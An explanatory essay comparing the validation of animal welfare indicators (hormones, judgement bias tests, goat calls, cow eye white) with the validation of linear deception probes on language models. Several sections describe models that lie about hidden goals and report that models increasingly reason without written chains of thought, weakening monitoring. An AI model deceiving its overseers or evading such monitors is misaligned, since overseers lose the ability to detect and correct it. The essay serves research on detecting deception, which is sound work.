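# Validating indicators of internal states when no ground truth exists: animal welfare science and deception probes

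## Feelings, intentions and the measures that stand in for them

Animal welfare science studies how well animals live under the conditions people keep them in, and much of it concerns what the animals feel. Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers in both fields try to detect inner states, such as distress in an animal or an intention to deceive in a model, and they have to infer those states from something they can observe. The inner state is the target of the measurement, and the observable thing is an indicator. Ground truth would be an independent, trusted record of the state, which neither field has in the cases that matter most.

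*Effects of Housing System on Anxiety, Chronic Stress, Fear, and Immune Function* compared laying hens in cages with hens in pens and measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in their feathers. Overall the caged hens had more of it, although the groups did not differ at any single sampling time, which the paper attributes to small samples. It concludes that the caged hens had experienced more chronic stress, possibly through repeated bouts of frustration. That may well be right, but the hormone mainly regulates ordinary bodily functions and energy balance, according to *The Effect of Egg Laying on Feather and Plasma Corticosterone Concentrations*, so a hen could also have a high reading because her body needed more energy. Hens cannot report frustration, and there is no other record of it to check the feather measurements against.

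A language model may deny having a hidden goal while a probe, a classifier trained to read a property from the numbers the model computes internally, gives the denial a high score for deception. The wording of the denial doesn't show whether the probe is right. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both deny having the same goal, one lying and the other honest. The researchers can tell which is which because they know how each model acquired its goal in training, but a user of an ordinary commercial model doesn't know this.

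### Three families of welfare measures

Animals cope with stressors through behaviour, hormones and the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and other involuntary functions. *Measuring Animal Welfare within a Reintroduction*, a study of water voles, credits this three-part division to Moberg. Most welfare measures fit within it.

The best-known hormonal measures are of glucocorticoids, which the adrenal glands release. The main one is cortisol in fish and most mammals, and corticosterone in birds, reptiles, amphibians and rodents. When an animal perceives a threat, the hypothalamus in the brain secretes a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to secrete a second one, which prompts the adrenals to release glucocorticoids into the blood. This takes minutes and follows the faster surge of adrenaline known as fight-or-flight. According to *Feather Corticosterone Measurements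 of Greater Flamingos*, the heart then pumps more blood, blood pressure rises, the body breaks down fat and protein for fuel, and the immune system is less likely to overreact. These effects help an animal survive a threat, but they would also help an animal that needed energy for some other reason.

A blood sample measures the hormone cortisol at one moment. According to the review *Stress in wildlife*, cortisol can reach four times its baseline within a couple of minutes of a stressful event, and it also varies through the day and between individuals, so a single sample is hard to interpret. Catching an animal and drawing its blood are also stressful, and may mask the level the researcher wants to measure.

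Faeces, urine, hair and feathers avoid part of this problem because they reflect what the animal secreted over a longer period. The review *Measures of physiological stress* says that they give an average over a period that varies by species, and suggests that they may be the only practical way to quantify chronic stress in wild animals. In some species, researchers can collect faeces without capturing the animal. Feathers take up corticosterone as they grow and can reflect several weeks of secretion, which is why *A sip of stress*, a study of young laying hens, treats them as a promising tool for welfare research. However, a short episode of intense fear may not show up in an average. Season, breeding condition, feeding and time of day also still affect hormone levels in faeces, as they do in blood.

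Behavioural measures are based on what the animal does. In a preference test, a researcher might give a hen access to two kinds of flooring and record where she spends her time. A stricter version makes her work for access, for instance by pushing a door that gets heavier, to measure how hard she will work for it. Approach and avoidance tests record whether an animal moves towards a person, object or place or keeps away from it. An animal that works hard to reach something presumably wants it. But a choice between two floors shows only which one the hen prefers, and she may dislike both.

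The judgement bias test is based on the finding in human research that anxious people tend to read ambiguous events as threatening. For example, a researcher teaches animals that a high tone means food and a low tone means an unpleasant blast of noise. Once the animals reliably approach after the high tone and hold back after the low one, the researcher plays a tone in between. If animals from barren housing hold back after this tone more often than animals from richer housing, the researcher infers that their mood is worse.

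That test is meant to measure valence, or whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Many physiological measures instead track arousal, which is how strongly the body is activated in either kind of state. Heart rate, for example, rises under stress, but *Exploring techniques to assess stress-related physiological responses in captive African penguins* lists exercise, a meal, a change in temperature and any task that needs attention among its other causes. Recording heart rate can also disturb the animal, since researchers may surgically implant a data logger or attach a transmitter to the animal's back. An artificial egg with a recorder inside is less invasive, but it works only with incubating birds.

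Researchers also count white blood cells. In birds, they treat a higher ratio of heterophils, which fight bacteria, to lymphocytes as a sign of stress. *Effect of Providing Environmental Enrichment into Aviary House* cites an experiment in which the ratio fell after researchers gave laying hens balls, apples, plastic bottles and other new objects. Some researchers also use acute-phase proteins, such as haptoglobin, as stress indicators. The levels of these blood proteins change during infection, injury or inflammation, so an animal with an infection will have abnormal levels however it feels.

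### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A researcher with a copy of the model can record every activation, which gives a far more complete record than anyone can get from a hen's brain. But the activations aren't labeled, so nobody can look up which of them, if any, correspond to an intention to deceive.

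A linear probe is the simplest tool for detecting deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using variations on roughly the following procedure.

1. Collect activations. The researchers took about 200 short factual statements and fed each one to the model as if it were the model's own reply. They did this under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They recorded the activations at one layer for each token of the reply. They left out the last five tokens, so that the probe would see "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.
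2. Label the examples. Activations recorded under the honest instruction get a 0, and those recorded under the deceptive instruction get a 1.
3. Fit a direction. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the examples labelled 1 score high and those labelled 0 score low. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far a given reply lies along it.
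4. Score new text. The researchers run the model on fresh material, record activations at the same layer, and average over the tokens of the reply.
5. Set a threshold. Any reply that scores above it counts as flagged.

The label in the second step records which instruction came before the reply. We can only infer that the model formed something like an intention to deceive when it read the word "deceptive", and a probe could score well in training even if the model had formed no such intention.

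Probe methods vary. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, labeled for whether the model outputs a statement that the transcript shows to be false. To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and take the difference between the two probe scores. This cancels anything in the context that would raise both scores. Some of their probes also read many layers and tokens at once, whereas a linear probe reads a single layer and token.

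Reports of how well a probe performs often give its false positive rate, which is the share of honest replies that it flags as deceptive. Suppose a probe scores nine replies, and the researcher already knows which are deceptive. The four deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five honest ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four deceptive replies and one of the five honest ones, so its false positive rate is 20%. A threshold of 0.75 would bring that rate to zero, but the probe would then catch only half of the deceptive replies.

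The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The deceptive reply scores higher in 17 of them (the exceptions are 0.6 against 0.7, and 0.3 against both 0.7 and 0.4), so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A result below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies above deceptive ones.

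If deception is rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even when its AUROC is excellent. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, and the probe screens 100,000 honest replies and 100 deceptive ones. It will wrongly flag about 1,000 honest replies. If it also catches 90 of the deceptive ones, only about 8% of its 1,090 flags are correct.

These calculations need labels, because nobody can count a false positive without knowing that the reply was honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers still lack examples they could confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. Strategic deception here means trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome.

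### Costly targets and hidden targets

Many sciences rely on indicators without facing this difficulty. In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Heather Browning (2023) gives three reasons why a scientist might need one. The target may be a composite, like socioeconomic status, it may be difficult or expensive to measure directly, like biodiversity, or it may be hidden, and so impossible to measure directly.

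An ecologist who uses the number of butterfly species as a proxy for biodiversity can check that proxy with a thorough survey of a few forests. She sees whether the butterfly count rises and falls with overall biodiversity, preferably in places where someone has also deliberately changed the conditions. After that, she can use the butterfly count alone and test other proxies against it. When the target is hidden, as a feeling is, no such survey is possible. Researchers can observe whether cortisol, heart rate and withdrawal vary together, but they can't compare any of these with the feeling itself. They therefore have to assume something about how the feeling produces the indicator.

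Browning, in *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, collects published scores for the quality of life of farmed animals, which people use to decide where money would prevent the most suffering. The scores differ even in sign. For chickens raised for meat, one estimate is +3, which implies a life with more good in it than bad, while others are −6, −8 and −13. The scores are not all on the same scale, so their sizes are hard to compare, but they should have the same sign.

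Browning sees some hope for measurement. If a researcher changes how animals live and several different measures respond together, a change in welfare may be the best explanation. Someone who doubts that any measure tracks the animal's experience can still rank the measures by how well they agree with one another. The first approach seems stronger, because a ranking by agreement will favour measures that share a fault, unless there is a separate reason to think their faults differ.

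An intention to deceive is also hidden, though not in quite the same way as a hen's feelings. A model can report its intentions fluently, while a hen cannot report her feelings at all, but the model's reports can't be trusted if it is suspected of lying. Researchers can also tell a model to lie or train a hidden goal into it, which gives them test cases where they know a good deal about its intentions. Welfare scientists have no equally direct way to produce a known feeling in a hen. Researchers lack this knowledge when they use a probe on a model that nobody has instructed or trained to deceive. To trust the probe there, a developer has to assume that spontaneous deception resembles the constructed kind in the model's activations.

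### Models that reason without writing it down

Developers have had another source of evidence about what a model is trying to do, because many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Usually, one AI system reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release.

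That evidence is becoming scarcer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the Institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. One of those properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models the Institute had tested before was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

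The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without writing anything out. They call this reasoning ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models improve.

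A probe uses a model's activations, so it doesn't need written reasoning, and it takes far less compute to run than a second language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with monitors given only an agent's actions, because they expect future models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Developers who use probes for the same reason will depend on them most when they have little text to check the results against.

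## How an indicator can be checked when its target cannot be seen

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they wanted tests to measure traits that nobody could observe. They usually validated a test by comparing its results with a criterion, an outcome they accepted as the correct answer. For example, an employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks identifies good workers by hiring some people who took it and seeing how well they work. But no outcome shows conclusively how prone to anxiety someone is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that even a psychiatrist's rating may be no more valid than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

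Their alternative was to study construct validity, the degree to which a measure reflects the concept that researchers use it to measure. Researchers work out what else should be true if the measure reflects the concept, then check whether it is. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with made-up results for a test called X. Students with higher scores on X have sweatier palms when told they have failed an exam, with a correlation of 0.50 (1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, how badly the student thinks after painful electric shocks, and scores on an existing anxiety questionnaire. In the example, these correlations are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.68. If X measured ambition, it would probably be related to social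 class and career aims, but in the example it is related to neither. These missing correlations matter as much as the others because they count against a rival explanation.

The predictions come from a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that connect a construct to observable things and to other constructs. When a prediction fails, it may be unclear whether the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. A researcher who revises the theory has to test the new version on fresh data, since she will have fitted it to the old results.

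Validity in this sense is a matter of degree. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which the researcher regards as separate from creativity. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The relevant share would then be roughly 36% to 84%, which is a wide range. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

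The AUROC of a deception probe belongs to the older, criterion-based kind of validation, with the researchers' labels as the criterion.

### Agreement and difference

Two measures may agree for reasons unrelated to their target. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. One of their examples is a 1937 study of rats by E. E. Anderson. On a running wheel, scores for hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as closely as each correlated with itself on a repeat test. Anderson also used an obstruction box, in which a rat has to get past a barrier to reach what it wants. Between the wheel and the box, hunger scores correlated only 0.48 and thirst scores only 0.33. Thirst on the wheel correlated slightly more with hunger in the box (0.35) than with thirst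 in the box. The wheel scores apparently reflected, in large part, how rats behave in a wheel, so their high correlation is weak evidence that hunger and thirst are nearly the same drive.

Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. To get evidence of both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

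In a hypothetical study, a researcher uses three methods to score a flock of hens, each giving one score for distress and one for arousal. For the hormone scores, she measures corticosterone as a sign of distress and adrenaline as a sign of arousal. For the behavioural scores, she measures how hard a hen works to get out of the pen as a sign of distress and how much the hen moves about as a sign of arousal. From a heart recorder, she takes the regularity of the beats as a sign of distress and the average rate as a sign of arousal.

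| | Corticosterone | Adrenaline | Escape effort | Movement | Beat regularity | Average heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosterone (distress) | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Adrenaline (arousal) | 0.35 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Escape effort (distress) | **0.55** | 0.22 | (0.80) | | | |
| Movement (arousal) | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Beat regularity (distress) | **0.23** | 0.56 | **0.22** | 0.51 | (0.90) | |
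| Average heart rate (arousal) | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.24 | **0.55** | 0.80 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely repeated measurements of the same score agree. They should be the highest in the table. The bold numbers are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait, and they should also be high. Correlations between different traits measured by different methods, such as the 0.20 between corticosterone and movement, should be low. Each bold number should at least be higher than the correlations of this kind that involve either of its two scores. Ideally it should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which here are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.80. Campbell and Fiske add that the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking that requires at least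 three traits.

Corticosterone and escape effort do well as measures of distress, since they correlate 0.55 with each other and much less with the arousal scores. Beat regularity was also meant to measure distress, but it correlates only 0.23 with corticosterone and 0.22 with escape effort. Its correlations are higher with adrenaline (0.56), movement (0.51) and average heart rate (0.80), so it seems to be a second measure of arousal. A researcher who had compared it only with corticosterone might have reported the 0.23 as weak evidence that it measures distress.

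Real matrices were often worse than this one. In most of those that Campbell and Fiske found, the method contributed more to the scores than the trait did. When two methods disagree, one or both may not measure the trait, or the trait may not be a single thing. "Distress", for instance, could cover fear, pain and frustration, which might affect hens differently. Even when the methods agree, the matrix above cannot show that corticosterone measures something distinct from hunger, or from anything else the researcher left out. Later statisticians turned the matrix into formal models, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these often fail to produce a solution, and researchers don't agree on how to specify them.

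### Causes, effects and Browning's four steps

A matrix shows which scores rise and fall together, but not why. For hidden targets, Browning proposes a procedure that relies more on changing an animal's circumstances. She distinguishes causal indicators, which affect the target, from effect indicators, which the target affects. Food, water and company are causal indicators of welfare, while cortisol and withdrawal are effect indicators. By the same distinction, when Natarajan and colleagues instructed Gemma to pretend to be deceptive, the instruction was a causal indicator of deception and the probe's score was an effect indicator.

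Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain call reflects how a goat feels. Browning's four steps would go roughly like this:

1. Assume a plausible link between some other indicator and the target, for example that better food improves a goat's welfare. The support for this has to come from outside the experiment, such as from what biologists know about how goats evolved.
2. Test the call against that indicator. The researcher changes the food and records whether the goats call more or less. If they do, and if the assumption is true, the call probably responds to welfare.
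3. Repeat the test with a different assumption, for example that goats are better off with companions.
4. If the call has passed, use it to test further indicators. These can be causal ones, such as different ways of handling goats, or other effects, such as the position of their ears.

In the second step, one indicator should be a cause of the target and the other an effect. The call and cortisol are both effects, so they vary together only when something changes the target. To compare them, the researcher would still have to alter the food or the company, and would need one assumption about that change and another about cortisol. Two causes would be no better, because there is no reason to expect them to vary together. For example, a farm with good food may have bad housing.

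The third step, repetition, is needed because a single result is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Welfare scientists often expose animals to something presumably stressful, record what changes, and then treat those changes as signs of stress elsewhere. Browning objects that they skip the repetition. All such tests share some assumptions, such as that goats have feelings, but they must not share the doubtful ones. Food and companionship presumably affect a goat through different mechanisms, so we could be wrong about how one affects welfare and still be right about the other. A call that responds to both could be unrelated to welfare only by a surprising coincidence.

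That argument is weaker if a more ordinary explanation covers both results. Food and companions may both excite a goat, so the call could reflect arousal. None of Browning's four steps explicitly requires a researcher to vary arousal while keeping pleasantness the same. Adding a discriminant test of this kind, as Campbell and Fiske wanted, would strengthen her procedure. It also helps to include exciting but unpleasant conditions, as the goat study she uses as an example did.

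The fourth step can also carry mistakes forward. If each link in a chain of validations has a 90% chance of being sound, a chain of five has only about a 59% chance of being sound throughout. Browning therefore recommends more than one test even when the starting indicator has already passed testing. She also mentions the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's proposal for shortening the chain. People can report which drugs make them happier or sadder, so researchers could give the same drugs to animals with similar brain pathways and see whether their play or calls change.

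### Mason's five tests

Welfare scientists have other ways to justify a starting assumption. Mason (2023), in *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful*, lists five tests for a proposed indicator and credits two of them to Browning. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, restates them for indicators of negative feelings and gives the main assumption behind each.

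| Does the indicator change... | Main assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| alongside the feelings that people report? | Humans and the animal share the relevant biology | Nauseous people help to validate drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs |
| when the animal meets something it avoids? | Avoidance reflects a bad feeling | Zebrafish keep still and stay near the walls more in tanks they dislike |
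| when something threatens its survival or reproduction? | Animals evolved to feel bad about such threats | Mice that lose their mothers early mouth the cage bars more |
| when it receives a drug that alters mood or pain? | The drug affects the animal's feelings as expected | Anti-anxiety drugs make rats spend less time in the enclosed arms of a raised maze |
| alongside indicators that have already passed? | Those indicators are valid | Scores for pained facial expressions rise with tooth-grinding and lameness |

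Each test an indicator passes should raise confidence in it, because the tests rely on different assumptions. The last test adds the least if the older indicators are doubtful. Avoidance and threats to survival are separate tests, because an animal may avoid something harmless or not be bothered by something harmful.

An indicator that passes validation tests may still miss some suffering or respond to something else. Mason discusses weight loss, which can be a valid sign of suffering in sick laboratory animals. But an acutely ill animal may decline too fast to lose much weight, and one with fluid building up in its abdomen may even gain some. An indicator may also respond to arousal rather than to bad feelings. Mason's example of good validation is research on whether cows show more of the whites of their eyes when they feel bad, which used several kinds of situation and a drug. Even so,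 she asks in her discussion questions whether future work should check that arousal isn't responsible.

Even a good indicator may show only that one animal is worse off than another. European Union law sorts animal experiments into mild, moderate and severe, so officials need to know how bad a state is. Mason suggests looking for measures that distinguish mildly from intensely aversive situations, or that respond to low doses of a drug. She doesn't think any of this can fully solve the problem of other minds, because feelings are private.

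### Is the procedure circular?

The case for cortisol as an indicator of distress in sheep would be circular if researchers believed isolation distresses sheep only because cortisol rises, and trusted cortisol only because it rises in isolated sheep.

Cronbach and Meehl answer a similar worry with the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury seemed worth measuring because it expanded in things that felt hotter. Observers agreed well on the mercury readings, which were also more regular than judgments by touch. For example, they gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Later, the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. People now trust thermometers over touch. A poor indicator can lead to a better one, provided that the new one also succeeds in ways that don't depend on the old one.

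The comparison with thermometers is limited because the people who developed them could feel heat, if crudely, whereas researchers cannot feel a sheep's distress. The nearest equivalent is what humans say about their own feelings, and to apply that to sheep, researchers have to assume that the two species are alike in the relevant ways. *Assessing animal welfare* argues that assessing farm animals' welfare depends fundamentally on such comparisons between species, both by analogy and by homology (similarity due to common descent). More experiments on sheep can show that the indicators agree with one another, but researchers still need this assumption to interpret any of the results as evidence about feelings. The procedure need not be circular, but it rests on an assumption that it cannot test by itself.

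Researchers can also reason in a circle by deciding what a result means after seeing it. Suppose a team expects enriched pens to lower corticosterone in hens, finds that it went up, and concludes that the hens were pleasantly excited. Then no result could have counted against the pens or against corticosterone as an indicator. Mason warns against this practice, known as HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Her laboratory screened the introductions of 71 papers on judgement bias and could not work out the aims of eight. She wants researchers to decide in advance what a rise or fall would mean, and to stop treating an indicator as valid once it has failed.

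### Dawkins and what animals want

The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins would avoid much of the difficulty by changing the target. In the 1980s she helped pioneer the view that welfare is about feelings, but she now holds that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Veterinarians can check its health, and preference tests can show what it wants, whether or not it consciously feels anything.

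In *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, Birch (2022) thinks Dawkins's best argument comes from experiments on people. When researchers flash an angry face too briefly for anyone to notice it, people may still sweat. Some people with damage to the visual cortex cannot see a face but can guess its expression better than chance. According to one theory, defensive reactions and conscious fear depend on different brain pathways. If that is right, an animal could react defensively without feeling afraid, and might make a "pessimistic" choice in a judgement bias test without feeling bad. Researchers have no reliable way to tell whether the feeling is present. Birch considers the evidence suggestive but not overwhelming, because a face that someone doesn't consciously see might still cause a conscious feeling. In one study, patients who could not see a stimulus reported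 whether it made them feel good or bad. But even a credible possibility that these responses occur without feelings is enough for Dawkins's argument, because it prevents anyone from validating an indicator of feelings with high confidence.

Birch objects that Dawkins's definition leaves out what makes welfare matter. A paramecium, a single cell with no nervous system, can be healthy or unhealthy and backs away from strong salt solution. It has something like wants in Dawkins's sense, but few people would think that ignoring them is as bad as ignoring a conscious animal's. Birch would keep feelings in the definition and accept that indicators will be hard to validate until methods improve. He also considers splitting the concept into "functional" and "experienced" welfare, but worries that researchers would study the first and presume that it tracks the second.

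Dawkins's approach seems good enough for many practical purposes. It can reveal problems that a health check would miss. For example, *A scientific conception of animal welfare that reflects ethical concerns* (1997) describes a calf that gets enough milk from a bucket but may still have a strong, frustrated desire to suck. However, a government would learn little about whether crabs suffer when cooks boil them alive from the fact that they try to escape, because they might do that with or without any feeling.

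### Wemelsfelder and what observers see

Françoise Wemelsfelder (1997) argues in *The scientific validity of subjective concepts in models of animal welfare* that feelings only seem hidden because scientists treat them as inner objects that cause behaviour. In her view, feeling and behaviour form a single expressive whole, and an observer can see an animal's perspective in how it attends to and interacts with its surroundings. Timidity and contentedness, for instance, would be styles of attention. Browning (2019), in *If I Could Talk to the Animals*, quotes her point that we may have some access to another's feelings even though we cannot experience them ourselves.

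Wemelsfelder still wanted scientists to test such judgements, and called for a qualitative method of doing so. Her later work *How animals communicate quality of life* describes judgements that combine many details of how an animal behaves over time and in different contexts. An experienced stockkeeper may well notice something in a cow's whole manner that counting her steps would not reveal.

However, observers can also see what they expect to see. Mason describes an experiment in which trained students watched videos of cattle after receiving false information about them, and recorded more panting in cattle they believed to be hot, even though panting is much easier to define than contentedness. Agreement among several observers would not be enough, since they might share an expectation, and in Campbell and Fiske's terms they would all be using much the same method. Wemelsfelder may be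 right that people can perceive some feelings directly, but a researcher would still need to find out which observers do so, and when. She could hide from the observers how each animal had lived, enter their judgements in the matrix as a fourth method, and see whether those judgements agree more with the other measures of distress than with the measures of arousal.

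## Animal experiments that change the conditions or give a drug

Welfare scientists can test an indicator by putting animals in a presumably pleasant or unpleasant situation, but this changes many things about the animals besides how they feel. An animal that sees food it cannot reach may be frustrated, but it is also hungry, alert and looking in a particular direction.

### Goats that expect food

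The goat study that Browning uses as her example deals with one of these complications, arousal, better than most. Briefer, Tettamanti and McElligott (2015), in *Emotions in goats*, looked for signs of valence and signs of arousal in the same experiment. They worked with 22 adult goats at a sanctuary in Kent, England, according to Neurocritic (2019), in *The Secret Lives of Goats*, a blog post that quotes the study's methods. There were four situations:

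- **Control.** The goat stays in a pen with hay and nothing happens.
- **Food anticipation.** Over three days the goat learns that a person will bring food it likes. On the fourth day the researchers record it as the person approaches with a bucket.
- **Food frustration.** The person feeds the goat in the next pen while the first goat gets nothing.
- **Isolation.** The goat spends five minutes alone, behind a hedge and out of sight of the others.

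The researchers presumed that anticipation was pleasant and that frustration and isolation were unpleasant. They worked out afterwards how arousing each situation was from the goats' heart rates, which were higher in the two food situations (anticipation and frustration) than in the control or in isolation. Since both food situations excited the goats but only anticipation was presumably pleasant, a measure that differs between them is unlikely to be a sign of arousal alone.

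| | Changed with arousal | Differed between pleasant and unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Faster breathing and a less variable heartbeat when arousal was higher | No good indicator |
| Behaviour | More movement, with the ears forward more often and sideways less often | Ears back less often and tail up for longer in the pleasant situation |
| Calls | More calls, at a higher pitch | Steadier pitch in the pleasant situation |

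The review *Utilizing vocalizations to gain insight into the affective states of non-human mammals* reports that the researchers acknowledged the gap in the top row. If they had compared only the frustrated goats with the control goats, they would have seen heart rate go up and might have called it a sign of distress. That would have been a mistake, because heart rate also went up in the goats that were about to be fed.

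Browning counts the experiment as an example of repeated testing, because it varied both food and company. But the only pleasant situation involved food, so a raised tail could mean that a goat feels good or just that it expects to eat. The experiment also had no calm, pleasant situation, such as resting beside a companion. In *Goat cognition and emotions*, Elodie Mandel-Briefer (2022) interprets her own study's results more narrowly than Browning does, taking a raised tail and a steady pitch as signs of pleasant excitement, not of good feelings in general.

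A later experiment compared goats that expected food, goats that faced food they could not reach and goats that heard a neutral sound. This time the goats held their ears back for longer in the neutral condition than in the unpleasant one, and their calls did not differ between conditions. Mandel-Briefer now suggests that ears held back may express uncertainty. She may be right, but Cronbach and Meehl said that a theory revised in this way needs fresh data.

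The calls seem to carry some information that goats can use. In *Goats distinguish between positive and negative emotion-linked vocalisations*, researchers played recordings from the 2015 experiment to other goats. The listeners reacted, after a delay, when a run of calls from one kind of situation changed to calls from the other. This makes it less likely that the difference in pitch was due to chance, but goats could learn to tell the calls apart whatever the caller was feeling.

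### Eye white in cattle

The amount of white visible in a cow's eye is easier to observe than the pitch of a goat's call. In *Eye white may indicate emotional state on a frustration–contentedness axis*, Sandem, Braastad and Bøe (2002) proposed it as a possible indicator of good welfare as well as bad. In the early experiments, frustrated or frightened cows showed more white than cows that had been offered something good. Tucker, Zouaoui and colleagues report in *Use of eye white and heart rate as dynamic indicators of welfare* that cows show less white when they feed and when they are reunited with their calves.

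Gentle handling has a similar effect. In *Looking into the eyes of dairy cows*, Blaszak, Proctor and Carder (2015) measured eye white before, during and after stroking in 372 fifteen-minute observations of 13 cows. The cows showed less white during stroking than before or after it.

All of these results fit the idea that eye white reflects unpleasant feelings. They also fit the idea that it reflects arousal, since stroking and feeding may calm a cow as well as please her. An even simpler explanation for the frustrated cows could be that they strained to look at the food.

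*The use of diazepam as a pharmacological validation of eye white* (2006) describes two experiments with diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people. In the first, the researchers tested 20 randomly chosen commercial dairy cows when they were hungry. Ten could see food but not reach it, and the other ten could eat. Both groups repeated the test after a dose of diazepam. The researchers predicted that the drug would reduce eye white in the frustrated cows and make no difference in the cows that could eat. In the second experiment, they compared cows with and without the drug as a stockman came in at feeding time, which the cows had learned to associate with food. They again predicted no difference, because these cows had no frustration for the drug to relieve. All the predictions held.

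The fall in eye white after diazepam is stronger evidence than a response to frustration alone. If the cows showed more white only because they were straining to see the food, the drug should have made little difference, because the food was still there and still out of reach. The result suggests that some state of the cow linked the situation to the eye. It also relies on a new assumption, that diazepam does to cows roughly what it does to people, which has little to do with whether unreachable food upsets them. Researchers use similar reasoning when they alter a language model's activations directly and leave its prompt unchanged.

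Diazepam is also a sedative and relaxes muscles, so it might simply make a cow's eyelids droop. If so, it should have reduced eye white in the cows that could eat as well, although they may already have been showing too little white for it to fall further. The cows that saw the stockman coming are a better comparison, because hungry cows that expect food are probably excited. If eye white tracked arousal, and diazepam dampens happy excitement as well as anxiety, the drug should have affected their eye white too.

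The order of the treatments is a weakness. The frustrated cows apparently got the drug the second time they were in the frustrating situation, when they might have been less bothered even without the drug. Giving half of them the drug the first time would have controlled for this.

Drugs can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to mood. In two earlier experiments, sheep that received diazepam paid less attention to a threat and more to food than untreated sheep did. They may have been less afraid, but *The influence of pharmacologically-induced affective states on attention bias in sheep* notes that diazepam can increase appetite, so they may just have been hungrier.

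### Rats and ambiguous tones

Researchers have tried both changes in conditions and drugs far more often with the judgement bias test, in which an animal has to respond to an ambiguous cue. Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, trace the test to an experiment with rats in 2004, which went as follows:

1. The rats learned to press a lever after one tone, which earned them a food pellet, and to leave the lever alone after another, which spared them 30 seconds of white noise.
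2. The researchers then moved some of the rats to "unpredictable" housing. Up to twice a day, at random times, something unpleasant happened: the cage might be tilted or unfamiliar, the bedding might be damp, or there might be a strange rat in the cage. The other rats lived as before.
3. After nine days, the researchers began to play tones with a pitch between those of the two training tones. Neither food nor noise followed these.
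4. Over ten test sessions, they recorded how often and how quickly each rat pressed the lever.

Rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press after the food tone and after the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also pressed less often, although that difference was not statistically significant. They showed no sign of expecting the noise more than the other rats did, so any pessimism was a lower expectation of food.

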